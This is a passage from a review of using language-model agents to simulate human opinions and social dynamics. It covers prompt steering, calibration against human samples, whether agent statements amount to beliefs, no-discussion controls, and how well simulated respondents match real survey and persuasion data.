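Whether a prompt is sound depends on the study's aim and research question. Steering means telling agents in the prompt to show the behaviour the study then reports. When the aim is to engineer a society, steering is the method. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a virtual society whose designers chose the starting norms and the direction of change, then let the agents that conformed best reproduce. The spread of the norm shows that the design works, but it would not be evidence that agents arrive at such norms unprompted. *The PIMMUR Principles* counts making most agents highly selfish as steering in a general study of how groups share costs, but not in a study of how selfish individuals behave.

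Agents are hardest to justify as stand-ins for people, and advice conflicts on how much to tell the agents about the study. *The PIMMUR Principles* recommends keeping them unaware of its hypothesis and design, because a model that recognises a famous experiment may act out the published result. Gui and Toubia recommend describing the design, so that the model doesn't invent a different background for each condition. A researcher can partly follow both by, for example, telling the model that a price was set at random but withholding the expected result. This probably fails with a textbook experiment, because the model can infer that result.

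### Exploring and predicting

Anthis and colleagues recommend the method now for pilot and exploratory studies, in which finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding a false alarm. They leave complete studies without human subjects for later. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that neither replication nor prediction should be the main goal. They think a simulation is useful if it suggests how a pattern could arise, as Schelling's board did, and that researchers whose agents vary too little should claim only qualitative, group-level patterns.

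Simulations used for exploration can be useful despite some errors, but the hints they provide must be better than chance. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a rerun of 156 experiments with simulated participants. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be about as likely for an effect that had not been significant with people as for one that had (0.81/0.83 ≈ 0.98), and a researcher would learn almost nothing from it. Some of the effects that were not significant with people may be real but missed because of small samples, which would make the comparison less unfavorable to simulation. For socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, where opinion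 researchers do much of their work, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

The predicted size of an effect is a better guide than its significance. Anthis and colleagues give the most prominence to a test by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. After adjustment for measurement error, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.91. This corresponds to about 83% of the variance, not the 91% that Anthis and colleagues report. Laypeople's predictions had a correlation of 0.84, and experts did about as well as GPT-4 where their forecasts were available. GPT-4 exaggerated the size of the effects, so its predictions are safer for ranking ten campaign messages than for estimating how many votes the best one would win. It was also forecasting from outside the experiments, with no agents talking to each other,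 so the result lends little support to simulated towns.

Prediction needs a stricter check, because small errors can bias a conclusion when they differ between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a case in which model-generated labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals built on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. It recommends statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. In its simplest form, for an average opinion,

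estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where f gives the simulated answer, N is the number of simulated voters, and y₁ to yₙ are the answers of n real ones. Suppose 10,000 simulated voters rate Voss at +0.6 on average. A random sample of 200 real voters averages +0.1, and the model had put those same 200 at +0.5. The correction is −0.4 and the estimate +0.2. The method saves money only if the model's errors vary less from voter to voter than the voters' opinions do. Otherwise the researcher might as well rely on the 200.

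The most ambitious use that Anthis and colleagues foresee is simulating a large policy that nobody could test on people, so the simulation could not be calibrated. They propose checking its parts against smaller human studies. That would help, but even if each simulated person reacts realistically, the simulation may still get the community's behavior wrong if it misrepresents people's contacts or institutions. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* compares a purely predictive model to a barometer, which can forecast the weather without containing anything that produces it. Accurate past forecasts are a good reason to trust such a model in familiar conditions, but there are no past forecasts for a policy without precedent.

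## When generated text counts as a belief

John Lin, the Smallville pharmacist, told a user posing as a reporter that he would vote for Sam Moore. When a human neighbour says "I will vote for Sam", listeners assume that the neighbour held this view before anyone asked, will still hold it tomorrow and will let it affect their vote. With John, it isn't obvious who or what would hold such a belief. It could be the language model, although the same model also writes the lines of Sam's critics. It could be John, a character who consists of a paragraph of description and a list of memories. If a researcher uses John to represent real shopkeepers, it could be those shopkeepers. Or nobody holds the belief, and the sentence is only a probable continuation of the prompt.

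John's sentence is at best a prediction of what real shopkeepers would say, not a report of the beliefs they hold. Surveys of real people can test that prediction whether or not anything in the computer believes it. The dispute is about the other three answers.

### Role-play, belief or just behaviour

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot plays a character much as an improvising performer does. They use "simulator" for the model together with the program that draws tokens from it, and "simulacra" for the characters. A character can have beliefs the way Hamlet does, but the simulator has none, not even pretended ones. Shanahan later wrote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that this framing lets people use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

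Their best argument uses the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without ever picking an object. If the guesser gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects, all consistent with its earlier answers. That could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

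The same check works for opinions. Tom Moreno told one neighbour that he disliked Sam and another that Sam had a good chance. A researcher could restore the program to the moment before one of those conversations and generate Tom's answer a hundred times. If 55 answers favoured Sam and 45 opposed him, Tom had no settled opinion, even if each answer fitted his record well.

A chatbot could, however, commit itself by writing the object in a hidden note, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, once a simulated town stores Tom's answer in his memory stream, that answer constrains his later ones if the program retrieves it. Another complication is that the role-play account concerns base models, while opinion simulations mostly run on fine-tuned chatbots. Shanahan and colleagues say that fine-tuning may start to break down the distinction between simulator and character.

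The rival view is that models do hold something like beliefs, though much depends on the theory of belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which define belief by an inner representation, with dispositionalist theories, which define it by the behaviour that goes with it. On interpretationism, which is close to the dispositionalist view, a system has whatever beliefs make good sense of its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that all viable versions of interpretationism, and of a narrow form of dispositionalism, imply that language agents have beliefs. It also notes that some versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs, so a modeller learns little from this conclusion alone.

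*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) rejects the common objection that a model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next token. It argues that the goal of training does not settle how a system achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they still track the truth about many things because it helps. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

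The best evidence for this view comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, who asked whether talk of beliefs helps an observer predict what a model will answer. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions, of which three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. From some of the answers, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed

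logit P(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The condition on βⱼ means that a stronger belief must make "yes" more likely on every question, so z can't serve as a code for arbitrary answers. For the most capable models, the method ranked unseen answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

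This is good evidence about models answering factual questions as themselves, but weak evidence about a persona such as Dorothy, because Smolin and Wilder did not ask models to voice the opinions of a person unlike themselves. It may even point to a problem for simulation, because the firmer a model's own view, the more it has to suppress when it plays someone who disagrees. The climate sceptics simulated by Chuang and colleagues drifted towards the scientific view.

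Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case five separate times, and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a belief should be attributed partly to the model and partly to the text already in its context, which in a simulated town means the persona and the retrieved memories.

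A modeller may reply that it doesn't matter whether the agents believe what they write. Schelling used counters on a board, which have no beliefs, to show how mild preferences can segregate a city. On this view, a simulation only needs each agent's output to change with its input as a person's would. If Dorothy's ratings rise and fall as a real nurse's do, the town's average will be right whatever produces those ratings.

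Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) reject this view in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*. In their invented example, simulated rural residents, planners, coastal residents and low-income renters all come to support the same flood-insurance subsidy, citing equity and resilience. None of them mentions displaced tenants. Each speech is plausible, but no agent reasoned its way to the position. Li and colleagues consider the objection that people also invent reasons after the fact, but answer that those reasons still draw on memory, values and some understanding of cause and effect.

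In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical objection. Human participants are useful to social science because their survey answers help predict how they act later, but an agent can match those answers without its own answers helping to predict how it acts later.

Neither objection defeats the behavioural view, because both faults would eventually show in behaviour. The simulated renters, for example, would not protest when someone announced evictions. Behaviour is enough for a simulation, but a researcher has to look beyond an agent's first answer.

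### Four tests for a stated opinion

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for calling something in a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use, meaning that the model relies on it to produce its output. They apply these criteria to internal representations, which researchers read with probes, small separate models trained to decode a network's activity. They prefer to examine internal representations because they doubt that behaviour alone reveals stable beliefs.

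Their list needs three changes to apply to a persona. Accuracy should be removed, since an agent playing a believer in a flat Earth should get the shape of the Earth wrong. Stability under rewording, which they treat as part of coherence, needs a separate test because prompts change constantly in a simulation. Response to evidence should be added, because they leave open how beliefs should change over time and a study of persuasion has to specify it.

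| Test | Dorothy passes if | What failure does to a group simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | she rejects "Voss would make a good mayor" and accepts "the town would do better without Voss" | The group's average depends on which statement the researcher chose |
| Stability under rewording | she gives the same answer to a differently worded question | A change between rounds may come from new wording in the prompt, with no persuasion involved |
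| Response to evidence | she warms to Voss on hearing that Voss will reopen the clinic, and not on hearing about the weather | Opinions spread regardless of what anyone argues |
| Effect on later action | she argues and votes in line with her rating | The ratings can't show who would canvass, object or stay at home |

Current models can answer coherently within one questionnaire. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had agents rate six statements about subsidies for electric cars, three in favour and three against. Scores on the two halves correlated at between −0.83 and −0.95, so the agents were not simply agreeing with whatever they read.

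Rewording the prompt was a bigger problem, at least in older models. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues found that models answered a political questionnaire differently when the prompt did not force them to pick one of the options, and that their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice. Kovač and colleagues found in *Stick to Your Role!* (2024) that the values a model expresses also change with context.

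The strongest recent models are steadier, at least on matters of fact. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice in three ways: act if the probability is above one third, act given that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. A consistent decision-maker who cares only about the expected result would act at the same probability each time. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest ones. Opinions about a candidate may be less stable, because there is no correct answer to keep the replies consistent.

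Looking inside a model doesn't guarantee stable results either. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy until the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy then fell to 40–60%. The probes had apparently picked up something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences.

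Li and colleagues say that models given a changed assumption, such as that the community runs the surveillance, mostly paraphrase their earlier stance. An agent may also respond to new evidence but not retain the change. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) found signs that influence between agents depends only on the current prompt, so an argument that persuades Dorothy on Monday would influence her on Tuesday only if her prompt again included the argument or a record of its effect.

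Mooney and colleagues tested whether agents' stated opinions matched their later behavior. They surveyed each agent alone to measure its preference on a topic, from 1 to 5, and its openness to persuasion. They then paired agents for a conversation and had another model score how much the two agreed, from 1 to 5. In their main example, which used the model Gemma 3 12B, pairs with identical preferences averaged 3.76 and pairs with opposite preferences averaged 1.90, as expected if stated preferences carry over into conversation.

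The agents failed finer comparisons. Pairs who both liked something scored about 4.8, but pairs who both disliked it scored only 2.6. Among pairs with opposite preferences, the least open agents agreed the most. Mooney and colleagues ran six such tests on nine models. Most models passed the two simple tests, but at most one model passed each of the four finer ones.

Some of these failures may come from the measurements. A judging model that mistakes a negative tone for disagreement would give too low an agreement score to two agents who share a complaint. One of the finer tests also assumes that two people with the same rating agree equally whether the topic is taxes or soft drinks, which is doubtful. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But a simulated opposition will never organise if two neighbours who both distrust Voss can't agree on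 it.

### Asking again without any influence

An unstable opinion is a particular problem for studies of persuasion, because it can move when nobody is persuading anyone. Suppose a researcher measures support for Voss from 1 to 5. Agents who read their neighbours' posts move from 3.0 to 4.2, and it is tempting to report an influence of 1.2. A second group has the same personas and answers the same survey equally often, but reads no posts. It moves from 3.0 to 3.8. The influence of the posts is then

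(4.2 − 3.0) − (3.8 − 3.0) = 0.4.

Two-thirds of the movement would have occurred anyway. The model may be biased towards Voss, or the ratings may rise because agents answer repeatedly with earlier answers in view. Subtracting this drift to isolate the influence assumes that the two effects are additive. That assumption may fail near the end of the scale, where agents have little room to move.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran this control on current models. Ten agents with one-sentence personas discussed electric-car subsidies for 20 rounds. In the control, agents answered the survey each round and remembered their own past answers, but neither wrote nor read any statements. The table gives the standard deviation of opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, which started at 0.47 in every group. Four of the control figures were calculated from the differences they report.

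| Model | Spread after discussion | Spread after re-asking only | Apparent effect of discussion | Effect after subtracting the control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.35 | −0.16 |
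| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.39 | −0.08 |

Claude Opus 5 agents converge just as far without communicating as they do when they talk, so without the no-discussion control, their convergence would look like an effect of discussion. Correcting for the control doubles the estimated effect of discussion for GPT-4.1, whose agents drift apart when they don't communicate, and reverses its sign for Claude Sonnet 5.

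Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues got different results with firmer personas, such as the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes large public spending on principle. When these agents only answered the survey, all of them stayed on their original side for 20 rounds in each of the five models tested, apparently because a persona that states a commitment leaves less for the model to fill in. After discussion, only 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents were still on their original side, so the conversation did change some agents' positions.

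In this control, the agents neither read other people's statements nor write their own. Writing alone can shift an agent, because everything it writes may appear in its next prompt. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) separated the effects of reading and writing in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave each of eight copies of a Qwen model a private brief about dividing a budget, then had the copies talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after the talks, each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. They then added up the absolute changes on the questionnaire's five traits.

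In two budget scenarios, the copies that talked changed by 0.92 and 0.91 points more than copies that only received a brief. Copies that wrote alone for the same number of steps changed by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than the brief-only copies, so solitary writing produced about three-quarters of the shift. The additional change from conversation, 0.23 and 0.20 points, was not statistically significant, with eight runs of talking and five of writing alone per scenario. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drift to interaction, which is right if interaction includes talking, remembering and writing, but it would be wrong to attribute the full 0.92 points to other agents.

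The election study therefore needs a third group, whose agents write posts about Voss but read none. If that group reached 4.1, reading the neighbours' posts would account for only 0.1 of the 1.2. All three groups should use the same prompts, including any reminder of an agent's starting opinion.

### Storing the belief outside the text

In most of these programs, an opinion exists only as text that the model interprets afresh at every step. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, store it as a number instead. When an agent speaks, the program turns its belief into one of nine phrases, from complete opposition to complete commitment, and a language model writes a comment to match. A second call to the model, the appraiser, reads the comment and returns a number e between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports one side.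 A formula then updates the listener:

α ← α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + e

β ← β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + (1 − e)

b = α / (α + β)

Here α and β are running tallies of evidence for and against, α₀ and β₀ are their starting values, and b is the belief. The starting total κ = α₀ + β₀ sets how strongly the agent's belief resists new evidence. The factor γ, which Akbar and colleagues fix at 0.7, gradually reduces the weight of evidence the agent has heard, but not the weight of the starting values.

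Suppose Dorothy starts with a belief of 0.25 that Voss would make a good mayor, and the appraiser scores Karim's remark about the parking charges at 0.8. With κ = 4, her tallies go from 1 and 3 to 1.8 and 3.2, and her belief rises to 0.36. With κ = 16, she is more stubborn, and her belief rises only to 0.28. If she kept hearing equally favourable remarks indefinitely, her belief would approach 0.50 with κ = 4 and about 0.34 with κ = 16. Without forgetting (γ = 1), it would approach 0.8 in both cases, because new evidence would eventually outweigh the starting tallies.

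Akbar and colleagues tried this with 20 agents and four language models, using an invented town's choice between expanding its railway and keeping its roads. They could rank the agents by stubbornness from how the agents' beliefs changed, which shows that this information was preserved when it was turned into language and back. When they mixed stubborn and easily swayed agents, the final beliefs closely matched a classic equation for lasting disagreement, with R² between 0.93 and 0.99.

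The stored numbers also revealed a fault that ordinary simulations would hide. In theory, a group of very pliable agents should settle near its starting average of 0.50. The groups ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with its smaller version, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Because the program had logged both each speaker's belief and the appraiser's score for the comment, Akbar and colleagues could trace the error to small, one-sided distortions that built up over many messages. Someone who saw only the conversations might have mistaken this error for a real shift in the townspeople's opinion in favor of their roads.

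The layer passes most of the tests for belief because its designers programmed in the behavior being tested. A formula updates Dorothy's belief in response to evidence, and the researcher sets how stubborn she is. A good argument and an empty slogan change her belief equally if the appraiser scores both 0.8, so the simulation loses much of what made language worth simulating. The formula also can't produce a tipping point, where a slightly larger committed minority suddenly wins over the majority, although experiments with people have found such tipping points. Akbar and colleagues tested a single topic with two sides and did not compare the results with human data.

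Li and colleagues propose a richer record, in which a language model would interview real people about their reasons and turn the answers into a graph of causes. In their example about surveillance cameras, a respondent thinks that transparency about the data reduces worries about privacy. When the program sets transparency to "high", the probability that the respondent has a privacy concern falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that they oppose the cameras falls from 0.7 to 0.2. A similar graph for Dorothy could link the clinic and the parking charges separately to her trust in Voss, so a reader could see which one had changed her mind.

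So far this is a design with an illustration, and nobody has tested it in a simulated society. It requires an interview for every kind of person in the town, and the interviewing model may misinterpret what people say. The graphs also allow no loops, so they can't represent two beliefs that support each other. A conversation can change Dorothy's beliefs only through links already in her graph. If Karim made her realise that higher parking charges would keep patients away from the clinic, someone would have to add that link, and if the language model adds it, the model once again determines what Dorothy believes.

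## Comparing simulated opinions with real people

To stand in for a real voter, an agent has to start with that voter's opinion and then change it when the voter would. Most comparisons with human data test only the starting opinion, because survey answers are plentiful and easy to score. Records of what people thought before and after a particular conversation are harder to get, and most studies that use them to compare agents with people date from 2025 and 2026.

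### Averages, spread and individuals

The survey work began with *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues turned lists of personal attributes into short life stories, had a language model answer as those people, and called the result a silicon sample. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, cite it as evidence that models can reproduce the opinions of demographic groups. But they also cite *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, which found large mismatches for particular subgroups and topics. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated respondents did not show the full variation of a real sample, according to the summary by Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*.

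The invented mayoral election shows how a sample can get the average right and still miss the spread.

| Opinion of Voss | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 real voters | 20 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 | +0.1 | 1.41 |
| 100 simulated voters | 0 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.70 |

A newspaper that only wanted the average could use either sample, but a campaign would need the real voters, because the simulated town leaves out the 20 people who would knock on doors for Voss and the 20 who would organise against her. Simulated discussions are also less realistic, because the agents start with more similar opinions than the voters do and need to change them less to reach agreement.

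Proma and colleagues measured both quantities with 12 open models. Each model played 341 real people, using descriptions of their demographics and personality. These people had rated political statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), with an average of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.25. Llama 3 8B had a fairly close average (2.39) but a smaller standard deviation (1.01). The larger Llama 3 70B nearly matched people on both, with 2.21 and 1.22. The reasoning model gpt-oss 20B had a much lower average (1.45) and a larger standard deviation (1.74). Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognizing this. Their low ratings would then reflect the models' own leaning rather than the people they were playing.

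Simulated opinions can match the overall distribution of real ones without matching what each person thinks. For example, randomly shuffling the real answers among participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged. Proma and colleagues therefore also correlated each model's ratings with those of the individuals it was simulating, and no model's correlation was above 0.31.

Language models also vary less than people on tasks unrelated to politics. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a verbal fluency task, in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none covered the range seen in people, and pooling several models did not solve the problem.

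Simulated averages for whole groups can now be very accurate, though simple methods are accurate as well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) scores a simulation by the total variation distance between the simulated shares pₖ and the real shares qₖ of each answer k:

TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

The error is the fraction of simulated answers that would have to change for their distribution to match that of real people. On unseen questions from surveys of a familiar type, the simulation had an error of 0.045, or between four and five answers in every hundred. A statistical model based on demographics had an error of 0.051, and using the national figure gave 0.056, so the simulation improved on the national figure by about one answer in a hundred. On entirely new questions, the simulation had an error of 0.047, worse than the 0.033 for Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples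 in the prompt.

### A thousand interviews

The most thorough attempt to simulate particular individuals comes from several of the researchers behind Smallville. It first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have since revised it as *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* and rerun it with a newer model. They recruited 1,052 Americans, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each person talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed an existing script and added its own follow-up questions. The interviews covered people's life stories, families, work and views on society, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

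The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Park and colleagues built agents by putting a person's whole transcript into the prompt and telling the model to imitate that person. Other agents received the person's survey answers, except those they had to predict, or both the transcript and those answers. For comparison, one set of agents received only basic demographics, including political ideology, and another received a paragraph the person had written about themselves, like the opening paragraphs in Smallville.

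People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues divided each agent's score by the person's consistency:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the agent predicts) / (share the person repeats two weeks later)

In the original analysis with GPT-4o, the interview agents correctly predicted 65.7% of people's answers, and people repeated 79.5% of their own answers, a ratio of 0.83. The table adds the later results with Claude Opus 5.5. Its last column shows the raw accuracy divided by 79.5%.

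| What the agent knew | GPT-4o, normalised | Opus 5.5, raw | Opus 5.5, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.71 | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.74 | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 72.8% | 0.92 |

The often-quoted figure of 85% for interview agents comes from an earlier version. The figures above leave out 27 survey questions that closely resembled questions in the interview.

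A normalised accuracy of 0.86 is less impressive than it sounds, because demographics alone give 0.74 and random guessing gives about 0.38. The score can also exceed 1.0. Suppose Dorothy says yes to a question nine times out of ten, at random. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a program that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.9 / 0.82, or about 1.10. An agent that scores 1.0 may therefore still have room to improve.

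A conventional statistical method did about as well as the best agents. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on the survey answers, and the trees predicted 72.6% of answers, compared with 72.8% for the agents with both sources. But the trees needed answers from about 840 other people to the question they were predicting, while the agents needed none, which matters when a researcher wants to ask a new question.

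Some of the agents' apparent accuracy about individuals comes from reproducing patterns that many people share. When Park and colleagues compared the pattern of five traits within each person on the personality test, the interview agents' correlation with the people they simulated was 0.83, but this measure gives an agent credit for reproducing a common pattern. When they compared differences between people on each trait, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for people's own repeat answers. In the economic games, the corresponding correlations were 0.11 and 0.44. None of the agents predicted choices in the games appreciably better than a rule that predicts the sample average for everyone.

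Richer information also reduced distortions in the sample as a whole without removing them.

| Measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
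| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's (median of five) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The correlations show that simulated people hold more consistent sets of opinions than real people do. A simulated conservative is more likely than a real one to hold every view that usually goes with the label, such as opposing a bigger budget for the clinic. The inflated effects can also lead researchers who use simulations to plan a study to recruit too few participants. For the four experiments with clear human effects, the interview agents' results implied that 3 to 20 participants per condition would be enough, while the human results implied that 21 to 145 were needed.

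The closest thing to an independent replication is less favourable. Peng and colleagues (2026) built digital twins, agents that each copy one real person, from more than 500 survey answers per person and tested them on 19 new studies. Park and colleagues report that these detailed personas barely improved on demographics. This may be because the twins' information was less closely related to what they had to predict. Park and colleagues' agents predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey, or from an interview that covered similar ground, and the extra information didn't help them in the economic games either. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting exercise habits. After the team had collected the data and run the first analyses, three of its members co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, so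 they also have a commercial interest.

### Flattened groups and tidy personalities

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models standing in for human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. The later analysis by Park and colleagues measures the extent of this problem. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same survey 200 times with no information about the respondent, and it gave the same answer all 200 times on 83% of questions. Agents given only demographics agreed with this blank respondent 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed with the blank respondent 64% of the time and with the person they represented 73% of the time.

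The paragraphs that people wrote about themselves did little to prevent stereotyping. Agents built from them matched the answers of a demographics-only agent 75% of the time, but those of the paragraph's author only 60% of the time. Many simulated towns, including Smallville, rely on paragraphs of this kind.

Agents can also represent some groups less accurately than others. When agents were given only demographics, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted political groups. Giving agents both interviews and survey answers reduced the gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. For racial groups, however, the interview alone widened the gap by 1.8 points.

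In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) asked whether a simulated population has the same personality structure as a human one. They repeated a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. Psychologists treat a group of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together, such as "talkative" and "outgoing", as a personality factor. The human ratings produced six factors, known as HEXACO, which include honesty-humility, extraversion and conscientiousness.

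Mercer and colleagues had GPT-4 write 310 biographies in the style of Smallville, with occupations matched to the census for England and Wales, and then rate each character. When they extracted six factors from the ratings, three (dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness) were coherent and resembled human personality factors. The other three had poor internal consistency, and nothing resembling conscientiousness or emotionality appeared until the researchers allowed a seventh factor. Some of the consistency scores were negative, which often happens when a scale adds up adjectives with opposite meanings, so the scoring may be part of the problem.

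The agents' ratings were also too regular. The strongest link between an adjective and its factor was 0.91, compared with 0.66 among people, and all 310 agents gave identical ratings for seven adjectives, including "murderous", "lewd" and "illiterate". Mercer and colleagues suspect that safety training explains most of these identical ratings. Results also varied between models, so the structure the researchers found is partly specific to GPT-4.

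### Which arguments change a mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Chen and colleagues took 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, both replies answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the post's author and judged each reply separately on whether it had changed their view.

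Agreement with the real authors was slight. Chen and colleagues measured it with Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed agreement pₒ for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so pₑ is 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached a κ of 0.178, which means it was right about 59% of the time. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a κ of 0.079 and was right about 54% of the time.

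The models made different kinds of errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many arguments, with false acceptances making up 38% of all its judgements, while GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had worked. Making every agent more stubborn would therefore improve some models' judgements and worsen others'. Even so, the models agreed with one another much more than with people. They favoured replies that closely matched the wording of the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

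These scores would be easier to interpret alongside scores from human readers who tried to guess which reply had changed a stranger's mind. The task is hard for anyone, and some replies may have failed only because that person never read them properly.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by controlling what people read. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 to +2, read three comments from ChangeMyView, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then played every participant. They received the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual starting opinion, and the same three comments.

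| Model | Average difference, person minus model | Average size of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's ratings were significantly too high or too low on average. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference, but it missed the typical person's final rating by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Its errors cancelled out in the average, as they would if it made Karim a point too warm towards Voss and Dorothy a point too cold. Such errors may be harmless in a survey average, but in a simulated town, agents with the wrong opinions talk to each other, and every later conversation builds on those opinions.

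The models also changed their ratings more often than people did, and by smaller steps. People often kept their original rating, but when they changed it, they tended to change it by a lot. Most of the models gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. Some were also affected by whether the statement was for or against a proposal, which made no significant difference to how people changed their minds.

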